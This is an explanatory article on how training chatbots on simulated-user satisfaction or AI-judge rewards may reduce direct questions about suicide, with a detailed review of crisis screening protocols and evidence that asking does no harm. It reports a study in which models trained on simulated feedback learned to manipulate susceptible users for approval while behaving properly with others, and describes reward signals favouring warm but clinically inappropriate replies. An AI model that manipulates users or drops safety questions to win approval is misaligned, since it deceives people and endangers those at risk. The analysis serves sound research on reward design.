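# Rewards from simulated user satisfaction and the questions that suicide-prevention protocols require

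## Rewards from simulated users and the questions a crisis requires

Developers use scores to train chatbots, making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. Sometimes the score comes from a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person talking to the chatbot, and reflects how satisfied or comforted that simulated person is.

Suicide-prevention protocols tell clinicians and crisis-line workers to ask directly about suicidal thoughts at the first sign of risk, whether or not the person likes the question. A reply that follows these protocols can therefore score poorly on user satisfaction. If a developer trains a model only on simulated satisfaction, nothing in the training keeps the model asking the question when simulated users dislike it.

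### How a chatbot learns from a reward

A language model can produce many different replies to the same conversation, some more likely than others. Researchers describe the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Suppose a developer draws a hundred replies to the same sad message, and thirty of them ask directly about suicide. That rate is a property of the policy. Nobody wrote it down as a rule, and training can raise or lower it without anyone deciding to change it.

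Reinforcement learning changes such rates by trial and scoring. The model produces a reply or a whole conversation, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that well-rewarded replies become more probable. This cycle repeats many times. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem by checking the answer, but consolation has no reference answer to check against. According to *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is why developers of empathetic chatbots have turned to evaluators that judge each reply against written criteria, and use those judgments as the reward.

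Preference optimisation works similarly, but from comparisons. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, marks one of each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and trains the policy to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation, compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation. Each reply's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and training pushes the preferred reply's score above the rejected reply's.

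The reference model also limits how much training changes the policy. *FairJudge* (2026), which uses the same method, describes the comparison as a guard against excessive deviation from the starting point. If a chatbot already asks good questions, the comparison slows the loss of that habit. But if the pairs consistently favour replies without a question, the policy still drifts towards such replies, only less far.

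### Why developers simulate the user

Training by trial and error needs many conversations, and some of them have to go badly, because the algorithm learns from the contrast between good and poor replies. Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Slingshot AI, the maker of a mental-health chatbot named Ash, give the usual objections to using real users for this: live testing is expensive and slow, and it may expose people to a system that behaves poorly. The last objection matters most in mental health, because it is hard to defend trying a worse reply on someone who may be suicidal to find out that it is worse.

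A simulated user removes the difficulty because it costs little and no one is hurt when a reply fails. It also lets developers return to the same moment, try a different reply and see what the simulated person would have said, which they cannot do in a real conversation. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey language models that stand in for an environment. They count simulated users among these models and treat this kind of what-if prediction as the models' defining function. They also arrange sources of training data on a scale along which both realism and cost fall.

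Developers know that the saving from using simulated users comes with a drawback. *MIMESIS* (2026), which builds simulated users as training environments, concedes that its results have not yet been tested with real people and that higher rewards do not guarantee that the learned behaviour benefits users.

### A mood score, a thumbs-up or a judge's choice

A simulated-preference reward is a training score based on a simulated user's satisfaction or mood, or on an AI judge's choice between replies, rather than on a real person's feedback.

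The mood score is the most literal of these rewards. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Chinese company Tencent, gives the simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, the language model playing the user works out how the reply would make such a person feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 before writing the user's next message. The conversation runs for at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. The chatbot is also instructed to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them.

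Other systems assign rewards reply by reply. *MICA* (2026) rewards each reply for moving the simulated user closer to having their need for empathy fully met. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) compares several possible replies to the same message and rewards the one that most improves the simulated user's emotion. How much of the conversation each reward covers matters when a question is uncomfortable at first but useful later.

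Many chatbots collect a cruder signal by letting people click to approve or disapprove of a reply. A developer can train on those clicks, or on a simulated user's imitation of them. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated clicks in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users for approval while behaving properly with the rest. People at risk of suicide are also a small minority of users, which is one reason to distrust a good average across all users.

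The AI judge is a language model that takes no part in the conversation and scores it against written criteria. In what *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pairwise judging, it picks the better of two texts. According to *EmoPrefer* (2025), such judges are attractive because they replace human assessors at lower cost and can then serve as the source of reward.

Developers often train a model on the judge's preferences without any intermediate step. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of how to make chatbots sound less artificial, sampled eight replies to each prompt, had a judge compare pairs of them twice, and used the pairs on which both verdicts agreed directly for preference optimisation. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant for a general-purpose model, in which a judge scored most replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, on criteria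 such as relevance, correctness and depth, and the developers kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They gave the judge different instructions for safety data. The judge's preference therefore depends on its prompt, and a prompt about helpfulness need not mention suicide.

### Suicidal ideation and the reason for asking

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish to be dead, such as hoping not to wake up, to a plan with the intent to carry it out. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the clinical evidence, cites national figures showing that 5.2% of adults in the United States, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide.

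Many of these people do not bring it up. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a British survey of people who had thought about suicide in the previous year, 91 of the 585 who answered the question (15.5%) had told no one. Most of the sample had already spoken to a mental health professional, so silence may well be more common in the wider public. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* notes that young people hold back partly because they expect stigma, but that adolescents often welcome the conversation once someone else starts it. It adds that talking to them about suicide does not raise the risk of an attempt.

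People give hints instead. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, describes young people's disclosures as indirect, ambiguous and spread over several messages. Someone who says they are "done with it all" may mean a job, a marriage or their life. Depending on which they mean, the right response could be sympathy, a plan for getting through the night or a call to emergency services. Helpers are therefore expected to assess how severe and how immediate the danger is. The protocols name topics to ask about (suicidal thoughts, plan, intent, access to means, past attempts). A required question is one that a protocol tells the helper to ask about any of these topics.

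Chatbots now receive many such hints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* gives ChatGPT's weekly users that month as 800 million, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

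OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially as its methods improve, and that a detector for something this rare has to tolerate false alarms to catch enough real cases. Definitions matter at least as much. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.21% were about mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a loose one. They did not count suicidal conversations separately, but the 23-fold gap is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage. OpenAI's 0.15% also covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who say only that they are worn out by life, whom a helper most needs to ask about suicide.

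A developer also cannot count on someone else to ask the questions a crisis requires. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody about it. Nearly 92% of the users rated the advice as at least somewhat helpful. Satisfaction rewards rest on ratings like these, which do not show whether the chatbot noticed the users who were in danger.

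### One message, two replies

An invented exchange shows where the two standards differ. Late in the evening, after discussing a bad month at work, a user writes, "I'm just so tired of everything."

The chatbot might answer: "That sounds exhausting. You've been carrying so much, and of course you're worn out. Be kind to yourself tonight. Things often look a little lighter after some sleep." This closing reply is warm, fits what the user wrote, and ends discussion of the subject.

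Or the chatbot might answer: "That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. Sometimes when people say they're tired of everything, they mean they've been thinking about ending their life. Have you been having thoughts of suicide?" This asking reply offers comfort, as the closing reply does, but then asks about suicide instead of ending the discussion.

Any crisis worker would want the asking reply, but a simulated user may well score the closing reply higher, for reasons that have little to do with what is good for a real person. The score depends heavily on the persona. The scenarios that Wang and colleagues used cover emotional struggles, academic stress, conflict with other people and plans for the future. If the description of a stressed employee contains nothing about suicide, the question comes across as a misreading, even an alarming one, and the mood score drops. Yet the chatbot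 can't distinguish that employee's message from one sent by someone in danger. A protocol accepts many unnecessary questions in order to find the few people at risk, whereas a satisfaction score drops with each unnecessary question and may not rise any further when a question does find someone.

The timing of rewards adds to this problem. *EIBench* (2026) includes a reward for every turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome of the conversation. Under such a rule, a question that frightens the user at the fourth turn loses credit there, even if it brings relief at the eighth. Scoring only the end of the conversation would help, but not by much if the conversation stops after ten turns. A mood score taken then can't measure the main benefits of asking, which come later, such as a call to a friend, a safer night or an appointment kept.

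Language models also seem to favor warm replies, whether they play the user or the judge. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rating possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts consistently overrated those that sounded warm or validating, including some that experts in suicide had judged clinically inappropriate. A judge with this bias would find little wrong with the closing reply.

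This outcome is not certain. If a persona includes suicidal thoughts and a wish for someone to notice them, the simulated user's mood could rise sharply when asked about suicide. EIBench's reward also counts willingness to engage, which a frank question might increase. A judge whose written criteria mention suicide risk could always prefer the reply that asks. And if a policy hardly ever asked before training, training cannot make it ask much less.

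Whether training on simulated-preference rewards makes a model less likely to ask about suicide is therefore an empirical question. The answer depends on how replies that ask and replies that don't score on average across thousands of conversations, in which most users are merely tired and a few want to die.

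## What crisis protocols tell a helper to ask

A researcher has to decide which questions to count before measuring whether training has made a model ask less often. Hospitals and crisis lines long ago wrote down which questions their staff should ask, in what order, and what to do after each answer. Their protocols differ a good deal, mostly because they serve three different tasks.

In screening, a nurse or crisis worker asks everyone the same few questions. A yes leads to an assessment, a longer conversation about how serious the suicidal thoughts are, whether the person intends to act on them, what means they have within reach and what keeps them from acting. In safety planning, the helper and the person agree on what the person will do when the thoughts return. According to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a guide for counsellors on the American crisis line, a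 finished plan ideally covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends, professionals and a safe environment.

These tasks are easy to confuse. A chatbot that asks whether someone is suicidal and then gives out a phone number has screened that person but has not assessed them or made a plan with them.

### The Columbia screener

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, is a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* describes it as suitable for all ages and many settings, with versions in more than 100 languages. The short screening version has six questions. The edition for family doctors and other primary care staff, Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), reads as follows:

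The helper first asks whether, in the past month, the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, and whether they have actually had thoughts of killing themselves. If they say yes to the second question, the helper asks three more: whether they have been thinking about how they might do it, whether they have had some intention of acting on the thoughts, and whether they have worked out the details and meant to carry them out. If they say no, the helper skips those three. The helper asks everyone the sixth question, which is whether they have ever done, started to do or prepared to do anything to end their life. If they say yes, the helper asks whether this happened within the past three months.

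The suggested response depends on which questions the person answers yes to. A wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or thoughts about a method lead to a referral to a mental health service. Intention, a worked-out plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months calls for a mental health consultation and safety precautions. Older suicidal behaviour leads to a referral. A general version from the Columbia Lighthouse Project adds a key with low, moderate and high risk. The organisation treats these responses as examples and offers, in *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, to help hospitals, primary care practices and other users work out their own.

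The skip to the sixth question matters in software versions of the screener because a person who denies having suicidal thoughts still has to answer a question about past behaviour. A chatbot that drops the subject at the first "no" leaves out part of the screener.

### The ASQ and the ninth item of the PHQ-9

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), an American government research institute, developed the *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Toolkit* for medical patients aged eight and over. It is for use in emergency departments, hospital wards and clinics, where many patients have come for reasons unrelated to suicide. The four basic questions take about 20 seconds. NIMH recommends that staff ask a young patient's parents to leave the room before screening begins.

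A helper using NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* first asks four questions: whether the patient has wished to be dead in the past few weeks; whether, in the same period, they have felt that they or their family would be better off if the patient were dead; whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week; and whether they have ever tried to kill themselves and, if so, when. If the patient answers yes to any of these, the helper asks whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now.

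A yes to that fifth question is an acute positive. The patient needs an urgent, full mental health evaluation and may not leave until staff have evaluated their safety. Staff keep the patient in sight, remove dangerous objects if they can and alert the responsible clinician. If the patient answers no, a trained clinician carries out a brief safety assessment to decide whether a full evaluation is necessary. NIMH allows an exception for an adult whose only yes concerns an attempt more than a year ago. If the patient answers no to all of the first four questions, staff need do nothing further for now, although a clinician who is still worried can override the result. Every patient gets the crisis-line numbers.

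NIMH also counts a young person's refusal to answer as a non-acute positive screen, but it does not count an adult's refusal as positive. The same problem of how to treat a missing answer arises for a chatbot whenever a user ignores its question and changes the subject, and the chatbot often has no record of the user's age.

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item depression questionnaire that patients usually fill in themselves. On the ninth item, they rate how often over the past two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The answers run from "not at all" to "nearly every day", and clinicians generally treat anything above "not at all" as a reason to ask more. They have to, because the item combines a passive wish to be dead with thoughts of self-injury, and a single answer doesn't show which the patient means. The questionnaire has no follow-up question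 to distinguish them. NIMH's toolkit includes a form that combines the PHQ-9 with the ASQ's direct questions about suicide.

### The American crisis line's standards

The ASQ is designed for patients in a building with staff. A crisis-line counsellor can communicate only by voice or text, and the other person can leave at any time. In 2007 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now the 988 Lifeline), then a network of more than 120 local crisis centres, introduced common standards for this situation, partly because of evidence that its workers often did not ask about suicide. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) explains the reasoning behind them.

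Workers on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline had to raise suicide with every caller. The Lifeline's *Suicide Risk Assessment Standards* (2007) recommended asking at least three questions: whether the caller was thinking of suicide, whether they had thought about it in the last two months, and whether they had ever attempted to kill themselves. If the caller answered yes to any of these, the worker had to do a full assessment under four headings.

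Desire covers the wish to die, hopelessness, feeling trapped and feeling like a burden on others. Capability covers past attempts, available means, intoxication and anything else that makes a person able to act. Intent covers a plan, preparations, an attempt in progress or a stated intention to die. Buffers are things that hold the person back, such as someone in the house, reasons for living, plans for the future or a good connection with the worker on the line.

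Joiner and colleagues also describe how to combine these factors. Desire without capability or intent usually means low risk, because so many distressed callers have it. Desire with either capability or intent means considerable risk, and how high depends on the buffers. When desire, capability and intent are all present, risk is high regardless of the buffers, since many people have died by suicide despite having family and friends. On this account, a helper who asks only whether someone has suicidal thoughts learns little about the danger.

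They gave intent its own heading partly because a study of suicidal callers found that intent to die at the end of the call was the only significant independent predictor of later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts. They concede that nobody had yet evaluated the whole framework.

The policy now in force, the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), keeps the four headings and cuts the prompts to two. Counsellors must ask everyone whether they have had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have taken any action to harm themselves today. If the person reports such thoughts, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment that covers the essential elements of all four headings. If the person reports such action, the counsellor must find out whether an attempt is in progress. If it is, or if the person is at imminent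 risk, the counsellor works with them on the least invasive step that will keep them safe, and sends emergency services against their wishes only as a last resort.

In the accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline says counsellors should ask within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages of a text conversation. They may use their own words as long as they get the same information. They need to ask early because someone who has already harmed themselves may need help before any conversation can usefully continue. This is a demanding standard for a chatbot trained on ten-turn conversations, because it has to ask by about the middle, before a simulated user has had much time to warm to it.

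Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* shows how one centre applies the policy. Its counsellors ask the two prompts directly but gather most of the rest by listening rather than working through a list. If they judge the risk to be moderate or high, they alert a shift supervisor, who can read a text conversation as it happens. Anyone who has had suicidal thoughts should leave with a safety plan, which the counsellor asks them to confirm or repeat in their own words. According to Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), centres in the network must also offer a follow-up contact to everyone who reports suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours, though people can decline.

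### How well the answers predict suicide

A screening questionnaire can be good at identifying people who are suicidal today but poor at predicting who will later die by suicide. Reports of accuracy often don't distinguish between the two.

The ASQ does well at identifying people at risk. RHYTTAC's *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (NIMH) and Toolkit* reports that in an emergency department study it had a sensitivity of 97% (the share of people at risk who screen positive) and a specificity of 88% (the share of people not at risk who screen negative). The study compared the ASQ with a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, which the young patients completed at the same visit, so these figures do not measure how well the ASQ predicts later suicide attempts.

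Prediction of deaths is much weaker. *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022), a review of 30 studies in adults, compares instruments by their positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a positive result occurs among people who later die by suicide than among people who do not. An instrument with a ratio of 1 is worthless. Most instruments had a ratio of 2 or below, which the review considers minimally useful. The C-SSRS screener had one of the best results, with a ratio of 10.3 (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 16.8) over the three months after patients left an emergency department.

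Even with a likelihood ratio of 10.3, most positive results can be false when the outcome is rare. Suppose an emergency department sends home 100,000 patients, 100 of whom (0.1%) will die by suicide within three months, and 6% of the others screen positive. With a likelihood ratio of 10.3, about 62% of those who will die screen positive, so the screener catches 62 of the 100. It also flags 5,994 of the other 99,900 patients. Of the 6,056 positive results, 62 come from people who will die by suicide within three months.

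That share, about 1%, is the positive predictive value. Changing the 6% assumption would change the size of the flagged group but not the 1%, because the odds after a positive result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, 0.001/0.999 × 10.3 gives odds of about 0.0103, or a probability of roughly 1 in 98. Only a higher base rate or a test with a higher likelihood ratio would raise the predictive value. The test also missed 38 of the 100 people who will die.

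*Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) asked British training providers and membership organisations to have their students and members follow national guidance against using risk scales to predict suicide. It reports a positive predictive value below 5% and concludes that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time, but that error rate applies only to positive results. The screener in the example above classifies about 94% of all patients correctly, nearly all of them people who were never going to die by suicide.

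The term "false positive" is also misleading for many of the 5,994, who will have had suicidal thoughts, reported them truthfully and needed help. An error does little harm if a positive answer leads to a longer conversation, but a great deal if it leads to admission to a locked ward, or if a negative answer leads to someone being sent home without care.

### Britain's objection to scales

Because these predictions are poor, *Self-harm* (NG225, 2024), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises professionals not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also advises against sorting people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Instead, a mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment, which is a conversation about the person's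 needs, circumstances and strengths, and work out with them what makes them less safe and what helps. NICE notes that applying the guideline is not mandatory.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extends the argument to all mental health practitioners in the country and calls fixed risk categories unacceptable. Its central evidence is that five of the 17 people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom each day are in contact with mental health services, and that staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. It also quotes a parent whose son was rated low risk after three checklist questions the day before he took his own life.

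Risk ratings can carry real information even when four in five deaths are among patients rated as low risk, because staff may give nearly everyone that rating. If 98% of patients were rated as low risk, for example, the remaining 2% would account for a fifth of the deaths and die at about twelve times the rate of everyone else. NICE's objection still holds, because a service that reserved its care for the 2% would turn away four out of five of the people who were going to die.

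In February 2016 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended screening all medical patients in all settings for suicide risk. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) supports this because most people who die by suicide see a healthcare provider in the months before their death, but most healthcare settings do not screen.

The guidelines disagree partly because they were written for different patients. NICE wrote its guideline for people who have already harmed themselves, who need a proper conversation anyway, so a quick screen adds little. The Joint Commission was thinking of patients with a broken wrist or a bad cough, whom nobody would otherwise ask about suicide. Some conflict remains, because ASQ screening normally ends when a patient answers no to all four questions, and NHS England does not want mental health staff to rely on answers in that way.

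The evidence behind NICE's position is also disputed. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE drew strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. In support of NICE, the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* summarises research in which most scales used after self-harm did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. NICE may well have overstated how much it knew, but the arithmetic of rare outcomes does not depend on its review and is reason enough not to treat a negative screen as proof of safety.

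NHS England still wants practitioners to ask about suicidal thoughts, intentions, plans and past behaviour, and about what has kept the person safe so far. It adds that these questions belong within a broader conversation and are never enough on their own. NG225 tells professionals to identify the means of self-harm, discuss removing them if the person still has access, and find out whether there is immediate concern about safety. NICE also recommends considering a safety plan, with much the same contents as the American one. Crisis guidance in both countries rejects the fear that asking about suicide plants the idea, and researchers have tested that claim directly.

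### Questions that invite a "no"

A helper can ask about every topic on the list and still learn nothing if the wording makes one answer easier to give. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) examined how psychiatrists phrase their questions. In 319 video-recorded outpatient appointments, 35 psychiatrists asked 77 patients a total of 83 questions about suicidal thoughts. Every opening question was closed, inviting a yes or a no.

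They sorted the questions by the answer that the grammar favours. "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" invites the patient to agree that they don't. "Do you become suicidal?" leans towards a yes. Three-quarters of the questions leaned towards a no, and the replies differed:

| Answer the question invited | Patient said no | Patient said yes | Patient gave a longer account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
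| No | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) | 62 |
| Yes | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) | 21 |

Patients were significantly more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when the question's wording favored a no (p = 0.013 in the article's main text, 0.016 in its abstract). The psychiatrist went on to another topic after a no. Patients who answered at greater length generally expressed ambivalence, and the psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or a no. In one appointment, a tearful patient said that at the moment she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist kept rephrasing the question until she answered "no" to one about past self-harm, then moved on to other symptoms.

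The study was observational, so the psychiatrists may have used the reassuring form with patients who already seemed well. McCabe and colleagues tested this and found that psychiatrists were not significantly more likely to ask yes-leaning questions of patients with more suicidal thoughts, but with only 21 such questions the test is weak. Habit seems to explain much of the pattern better, because 24 of the 35 psychiatrists always asked questions that leaned towards a no and seven always asked questions that leaned towards a yes. Most of the patients had schizophrenia, and fewer than half of those invited agreed to take part, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people.

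McCabe and colleagues count "any" and "ever" among the words that tilt a question towards a no. They cite a randomised trial in which doctors uncovered more of their patients' concerns by asking about "some" other concerns than by asking about "any". Official screening questions use these words too. Both the C-SSRS and the 988 Lifeline ask about "any thoughts", and the ASQ asks whether the patient has "ever" tried to kill themselves. These questions are much milder than "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which NHS England gives as an example of what to avoid. It suggests instead first remarking that many people have thoughts about ending their lives and then asking whether this person has had them.

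Training a model on user satisfaction can also worsen how it words its questions. Counting how often a chatbot asks about suicide would not detect a shift towards questions like "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, though?", which a simulated user with no suicidal thoughts would find easy to dismiss.

### The questions on which the protocols agree

The short screeners do not cover everything by themselves, and some topics come up only in the assessment or the safety plan that follows a yes. Taken as whole procedures, the American and British protocols agree that a helper who sees signs of risk should find out:

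- whether the person is having thoughts of suicide, or has had them recently;
- whether they have a plan;
- whether they intend to act on it;
- whether they have access to the means;
- whether they have attempted suicide before, and how recently.

None of these protocols was written for a chatbot. The 988 Lifeline's protocol comes closest because it covers text conversations, but its counsellors have a supervisor on shift and can send emergency services. A nurse using the ASQ can keep the patient in sight. A chatbot can ask the same questions without any of this support, and its developer has to decide what should happen when a user answers yes.

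## Studies of people who are asked about suicide

Many professionals fear that asking someone about suicide could give them the idea or make existing thoughts worse. Doctors call harm caused by an assessment or treatment an iatrogenic effect. Researchers meet the same fear from the ethics committees that must approve their studies. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2009 survey in which 65% of medical ethics committee members believed that taking part in suicide research would be bad for patients.

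If the committee members were right that the question does harm, a reward that trained a chatbot to stop asking it would benefit users. But people might dislike the question even if it is harmless, and a satisfaction score would reflect that dislike either way. Harm and dislike therefore need separate evidence, and most of the research is about harm.

### A trial in six American high schools

*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) describes a randomised trial that tested whether screening for suicide upsets young people or makes them suicidal. Between 2002 and 2004, researchers gave 2,342 students in New York State two surveys, two days apart. They randomly assigned whole classes to a first survey with questions about suicide (1,172 students) or without them (1,170). The second survey asked everyone about suicidal thoughts. Because the assignment was random,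 a large difference between the groups in the second survey would have been hard to explain except as an effect of the questions.

The differences were small. Two days after the first survey, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others (p = 0.49). On a mood questionnaire, students who had seen the questions had an average distress score of 5.5 points straight after the first survey, compared with 5.1 for the others, and 4.3 compared with 3.9 two days later. Scores varied far more between individual students, with standard deviations of 9 to 10 points. Depressive feelings were also slightly more common among those who had seen the questions (13.3% compared with 11.0%, p = 0.19). Students who had seen the questions did slightly worse in every comparison, but this adds little evidence of harm because the measures come from the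 same students and tend to move together.

The researchers looked separately at students with symptoms of depression, substance use problems or a past suicide attempt, whom one might expect the questions to hurt most, and found no sign of harm. Depressed students who had seen the questions were less distressed than depressed students who had not (p = 0.01), and those with a past attempt were less suicidal if they had seen the questions (p = 0.02). Psychiatry Online reports that 18.9% of the depressed students who saw the questions had suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who did not. Gould, who led the trial, suggested that being asked may have relieved students who were afraid to raise the subject themselves. That is plausible, but with several subgroups and several outcomes, some favourable p-values will occur by chance, so these results are only weak evidence of a benefit.

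### What "no significant effect" can rule out

A p-value of 0.49 means that a gap of this size would often arise by chance if the questions had no effect, but it does not show that the effect is zero. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives an interval from 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 2.4 points more. The real interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats students as individually assigned, while the researchers assigned whole classes.

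If the questions had doubled the rate of suicidal thoughts, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it, so the trial rules out an effect that large. But they could easily have missed an effect on one student in 40.

Rarer outcomes are much harder to exclude. Even if none of the 1,172 students had attempted suicide in the days after the first survey, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as about 1 in 390, using the statistical rule of thumb of three divided by the number of people observed. Deaths are rarer still, and no trial of a few thousand people could show that asking about suicide never contributes to one.

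This limit is not a good reason to stop asking. The possible harm is small and hypothetical, whereas a helper who never asks will certainly miss some people who are in danger and would have said so if asked.

### Pooling the studies

The meta-analysis *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles to narrow the uncertainty that each study leaves. The researchers in those studies had set out to look for harm from asking about suicide and had followed people over time. The meta-analysis found no significant harmful effect and concluded that the results should allay the fear that asking does harm.

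Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled the eight that compared people who answered questions about suicide with people who did not. They found no statistically significant effect, immediate or later, on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury without suicidal intent, or psychological distress. But the randomised trials in their review had a low or unclear risk of bias and the other studies were of low to moderate quality, so they want more good trials before anyone concludes firmly that asking does no harm.

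A third meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), reported a benefit. It combined 18 published and unpublished studies in which participants answered questions about suicide or saw other material related to it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = −0.13, p < 0.001). Adolescents improved nearly twice as much as adults. The odds of suicidal behaviour were also lower (odds ratio 0.714, p < 0.05). If 5% of people would otherwise have shown such behaviour, that ratio would reduce the figure to about 3.6%.

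The fall in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence that asking helps, because Blades and colleagues describe it as a change from before exposure to after. People often join a suicide study during a bad stretch, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later whatever the researchers did. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that recovery from an effect of the questions. The fall is still evidence against serious harm, since a strongly harmful question should have produced a rise.

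The three reviews searched much the same small literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Still, they differed in which studies they included and how they compared them, and none found harm, as one would expect if asking about suicide is safe for nearly everyone.

### Asking the same person many times

A chatbot may talk to the same person every night, and a protocol could require it to ask about suicide on many of those nights. The closest research uses ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone app sends people short questionnaires several times a day. As with a chatbot, software asks the questions and no clinician is present.

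In *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?*, Law and Furr randomly assigned 282 adults to different kinds of assessment. Many of them had borderline personality disorder, a condition with unstable moods and a high risk of suicide. According to Kivelä and colleagues, one group answered questions about suicidal thoughts for 14 days, while the other answered questions about negative experiences that never mentioned suicide. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. Law and Furr acknowledge that a handful of effects reached or approached significance. About one comparison in 20 crosses the usual threshold when there is no real effect, so a handful among many is not alarming, though it does not prove that every effect was zero.

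Kivelä and colleagues also cite a study of 101 adults with active suicidal thoughts in the past week. The researchers varied how often participants answered questions and saw no negative effect on how severe the thoughts were.

In China, *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (2024) followed 83 outpatients with mood disorders, whose average age was 21, for a median of 14 days. They completed 3,105 questionnaires, and their suicidal thoughts became slightly milder as the surveys went on. The questions may have contributed little to this improvement, because every participant had made a safety plan at the start, and a trained investigator contacted participants within 15 minutes when they reported strong suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that only asked the questions would lack this support, which may have helped more than the questions did. Patients also differed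 in how their thoughts changed, and a few gave negative feedback. One said that filling in the questionnaire focused attention on negative emotions and might have amplified them.

Hennefield and colleagues (2026), summarised in National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, studied the youngest participants, 192 children in Missouri who were about ten years old on average. The children answered an online version of the ASQ for a year. The 68 with no history of suicidal thoughts received it monthly, and the 124 with such a history received it weekly. Children who completed more surveys did not have significantly more positive results in either group, and a positive result did not become significantly more likely as the surveys went on.

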